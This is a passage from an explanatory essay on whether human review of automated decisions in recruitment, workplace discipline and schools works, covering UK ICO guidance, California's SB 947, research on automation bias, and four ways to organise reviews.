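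The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has begun to fill the gap. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), the ICO looks for a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and who has the authority, discretion and competence to do so. For its report *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires. The employers had volunteered, so the report can't show how common this is, and they may well be more careful than other employers. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, final guidance is expected later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

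### California

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the decision. A reviewer who can't do so, or who finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, can stop the employer from using it. The employer must then give the employee a written notice naming someone to contact, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

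National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. The reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag. The Meta employees allege this kind of mistake.

The law doesn't require the reviewer to look beyond the software's own data, though it works less well if she doesn't. She may corroborate the decision with either the data that produced the output or other information, such as personnel files and interviews. When software flags Ruth's three refunds to one address, a reviewer could confirm the three refunds in the log and approve the dismissal without learning about the faulty routers. An earlier version of the law, summarised in an analysis for the California Legislature, required the reviewer to conduct an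 independent investigation, but the final law dropped that requirement.

National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily". An employer could argue that a manager gave the software's output only some weight, in which case most of the law's duties wouldn't apply. But once someone shows that the employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that the manager did so. The penalty is $500 per violation, which wouldn't deter a large company by itself, though a court can also award damages and legal fees.

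The law does not cover hiring. A broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have applied to almost all employment decisions and to independent contractors too, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

### The 450 applicants nobody judged

Suppose 600 people apply for a job. Software rejects 450 of them, and a manager reads the other 150 applications, interviews ten people and hires one. The software alone decided the outcome for three quarters of the applicants, even though the employer can truthfully say that a human made the final choice.

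Whether a human made the decision therefore depends on which applicant's case you consider. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who receives candidates marked green, amber and red, looks carefully at the green ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time. British employers may still reject people this way. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells applicants that a score below a threshold may lawfully end their application before a recruiter sees it, if the safeguards are in place. In California, the new law wouldn't help the 450, because they were never employees.

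The manager would need 22.5 hours to spend three minutes on each of the 450 cases. At ten seconds each, she could finish in 75 minutes, and the company's records would show a human decision for every one. A law that only requires a person to take part would make the ten-second reviews attractive.

The manager also can't learn from the software's mistakes, because she never sees the applicants it rejects. If 30 of those 450 would have been excellent, she won't find out. She concludes that the software works because she reads 150 decent applications and hires someone good.

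The example shows only that an employer can't answer a complaint from one of the 450 applicants by pointing to the care it took over the other 150. It isn't evidence that the decisions about the 450 were wrong. Employers rejected people without reading their applications long before they had software, and a tired manager with 600 CVs might judge them worse than a test would.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

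The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people can't provide the oversight most of these policies expect. Studies repeatedly find that reviewers defer to bad advice, override good advice, and can't reliably tell one from the other. Green thinks such policies can also do harm, because an agency can promise that a person will check the results and so adopt a flawed tool it couldn't otherwise justify. The employee who does the checking then gets the blame when something goes wrong.

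Green wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate, and to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case and reject it. This would catch tools that nobody should use, which an individual reviewer can't do. It would not help someone like Amina, whose problem is that an otherwise reasonable tool doesn't fit her.

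The largest review of the evidence is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. The combination usually did better than the person alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where someone had to choose between options, which is what most reviewers do.

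Two of the experiments show how this happens. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In the other, people identifying birds in photographs scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. Across the studies, Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations tended to gain when the human was the better of the two and to lose when the AI was. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

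A reviewer is therefore most likely to reduce accuracy where the software is already better than she is, in line with the earlier arithmetic on overriding. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved current language models, and most didn't give the person any facts that the AI lacked. A teacher who has talked to Amina is in a better position than someone looking at the same hotel review as the AI. The results are still evidence against laws that treat a human's presence as a safeguard regardless of what that human knows.

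More recent experiments have tested over-reliance directly. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of different races with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Some did so even though they thought the recommendations were poor. The participants weren't choosing real colleagues, and a recruiter might be more careful. But a reviewer who adopts the software's bias is worse than no reviewer, because her approval makes the result look independently checked.

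The AI Act relies on training, but in one study a course on using AI evidently didn't protect doctors from the effects of wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course. The doctors who saw correct advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. The study included only 44 doctors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

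In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant. In the first experiment, accuracy rose 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell 15 points when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. Consulting it also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they were doing improved their results, but they still did worse with a faulty assistant than without one.

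Reviewers don't always defer to software. The child protection workers in Allegheny County noticed many of the faulty scores, and the employment caseworkers in the study that Liu and colleagues cite mostly ignored their tool. Reviewers need some way to tell which cases the software has got wrong, because telling them to trust it less would lead them to reject more of its good advice.

### The right to be an exception

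Cen and Raghavan propose giving the person affected by a decision a legal right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. Under this right, an organisation couldn't presume that its model suits a particular person just because the model is accurate on average. Before doing something harmful to that person, the organisation would have to consider how much harm the decision could do, how individualised the model is, and how much uncertainty remains.

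Harm comes first because it determines how demanding the other two tests are. If Amina's score only decides whether she gets an email about a homework club, the school hardly needs to think about it. If the score could keep her out of an exam course, the school should presume she may be an exception until it has good reason to think otherwise.

Individualisation concerns how much relevant information the model uses. The model at Amina's school uses too little for a serious decision about her, since adding a single feature cut her score from 30% to 10%.

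The uncertainty test would still matter if the school knew everything about Amina. Cen and Raghavan distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which no information available at the time could remove. Asking Amina what happened would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. Cen and Raghavan imagine a court that must decide at birth whether to lock someone up for life because they might one day commit murder. Even a model that used every fact about the baby would leave far too much uncertainty to justify doing so. Excluding Amina from a course is a much smaller harm, but a 10% or even a 30% chance that she will leave school is weak grounds for it.

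Amina wouldn't have to prove that the score was wrong, which would be impossible before she left or graduated. Cen and Raghavan draw a comparison with a court that sentences people by tossing a coin. Some of the sentences will happen to be right, but the court has still wronged the defendants who received them. By the same reasoning, a school can respect Amina's right and still make a mistake about her.

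They suggest a procedure for complaints with three stages, modelled on American discrimination law:

1. Amina shows that the school neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. She could point out that it never asked about a sudden block of absences.
2. The school can reply that doing better would have taken too many resources or harmed other people disproportionately.
3. Amina can answer with a workable alternative, such as a five-minute conversation with every pupil whose attendance drops sharply and then recovers.

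This would have changed the argument in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about a defendant whose sentencing judge had consulted a risk score with a secret formula. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal in 2016, partly because he could have checked and corrected the information that went into the score. Amina could check hers too, but she would find it correct, because she did attend 80% of the time. She objects to what the figure leaves out, and a right to correct errors doesn't cover that.

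Cen and Raghavan don't specify how much certainty a given harm requires, so two schools could apply the three tests and reach different conclusions. The advice to choose the less harmful option when in doubt also fails when places are scarce, as with the school's ten mentors. Software could pass all three tests if it prompted Amina to explain her absences, took her answer into account and didn't act on a doubtful prediction. Huq, who prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, might accept much of this.

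### Four ways to organise a review

An organisation that wants its reviewers to contribute something has several options. They cost different amounts, and they help different people.

**Judging before seeing the score.** If Amina's teacher writes down her own opinion before she sees the score, the score can't influence it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. In the experiment, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, but participants tended to dislike the methods that worked best.

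The evidence is mixed. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI, and some recorded their own view before seeing its findings. Those who did so agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and were less willing to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. People may defend whatever they wrote down. Recording a view first suits reviewers who have information that the software lacks. It also gives the school a record of independent opinions, so it can check later whether they improved its predictions, as Alur and colleagues did with doctors. But it takes a lot of time, because the reviewer has to assess every case in full, which comes to 30 hours for 600 applicants at three minutes each.

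**Sampling rejections.** The manager could read 30 of the 450 rejected applications, chosen at random, in an hour and a half. If the software wrongly rejected one in ten of these people, the chance that her sample contains none of them is about 4%. If it wrongly rejected one in a hundred, she has about a one in four chance of seeing any. A sample this size can therefore reveal a common fault quickly but will probably miss a rare one, and there may be few applicants who are unusual in the way Ruth is.

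This works only if the manager can recognise a good applicant on paper. She would learn more by interviewing some of the rejected applicants and hiring those who did well, because the company could then see how they performed. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) offers some support for this. Using a large company's records, it estimates that software which deliberately selects some applicants it knows little about would find a better and more diverse group of candidates than the company's recruiters did. The remaining 420 applicants gain nothing directly from a sample, so sampling can't satisfy anyone who thinks each of them was owed a human decision.

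**Sending uncertain cases to a person.** Software can decide the clear cases and leave the rest. *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns from past cases when to rely on an AI's reading of a scan and when to leave it to a doctor. On stored breast-screening scans from Britain, it would have produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual procedure, in which two doctors read each scan, and cut the doctors' work by 66%, without missing more cancers. These are the best results for any of the four designs, but they come from old records rather than from use in a clinic. The approach would also be harder to use in hiring, because an employer rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have done, whereas a hospital usually finds out eventually who had cancer.

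As with original exam answers, though, the software may be confident when it is wrong. If a CV without a customer service employer nearly always belongs to a weak applicant, Ruth's low score will look like a clear case and nobody will review it. Running two models and having a teacher review the pupils they disagree on would catch more of these errors, but both models could still miss a pupil whose reason is not in the records.

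**Hearing the person affected.** Of the four designs, only this one can reliably bring in a fact that neither the software nor the reviewer had. Uber would have heard the drivers' accounts of what happened, and a five-minute conversation with Amina would reveal more than any analysis of her attendance. British law already requires this for solely automated decisions, but only for people who come forward. California's law mentions interviews but makes them optional.

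Less is known about whether hearings make decisions more accurate than about how people feel about hearings. In a 1990 experiment reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave students a task and let some of them comment on the goal they had to meet. Students who could comment before the experimenter set the goal thought the procedure fairest. But those who could comment only afterwards, when it couldn't change anything, still thought it fairer than students with no say did. An employer could therefore make its staff feel better treated by holding hearings that never change a decision. Whether hearings improve decisions depends on how often they change the outcome and whether those changes turn out to be right.

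Hearings take time and, like appeals, favour confident people. If one in ten of the 450 rejected applicants asked for a ten-minute call, the manager would spend seven and a half hours on the phone. She might still not hear from Ruth, who may assume that a company which rejected her in seconds has no interest in her market stall. The employer could reach more people like Ruth by asking all applicants, before the software scores them, whether the form misses anything about their experience. A person or software would then have to read the answers and be able to act on them.
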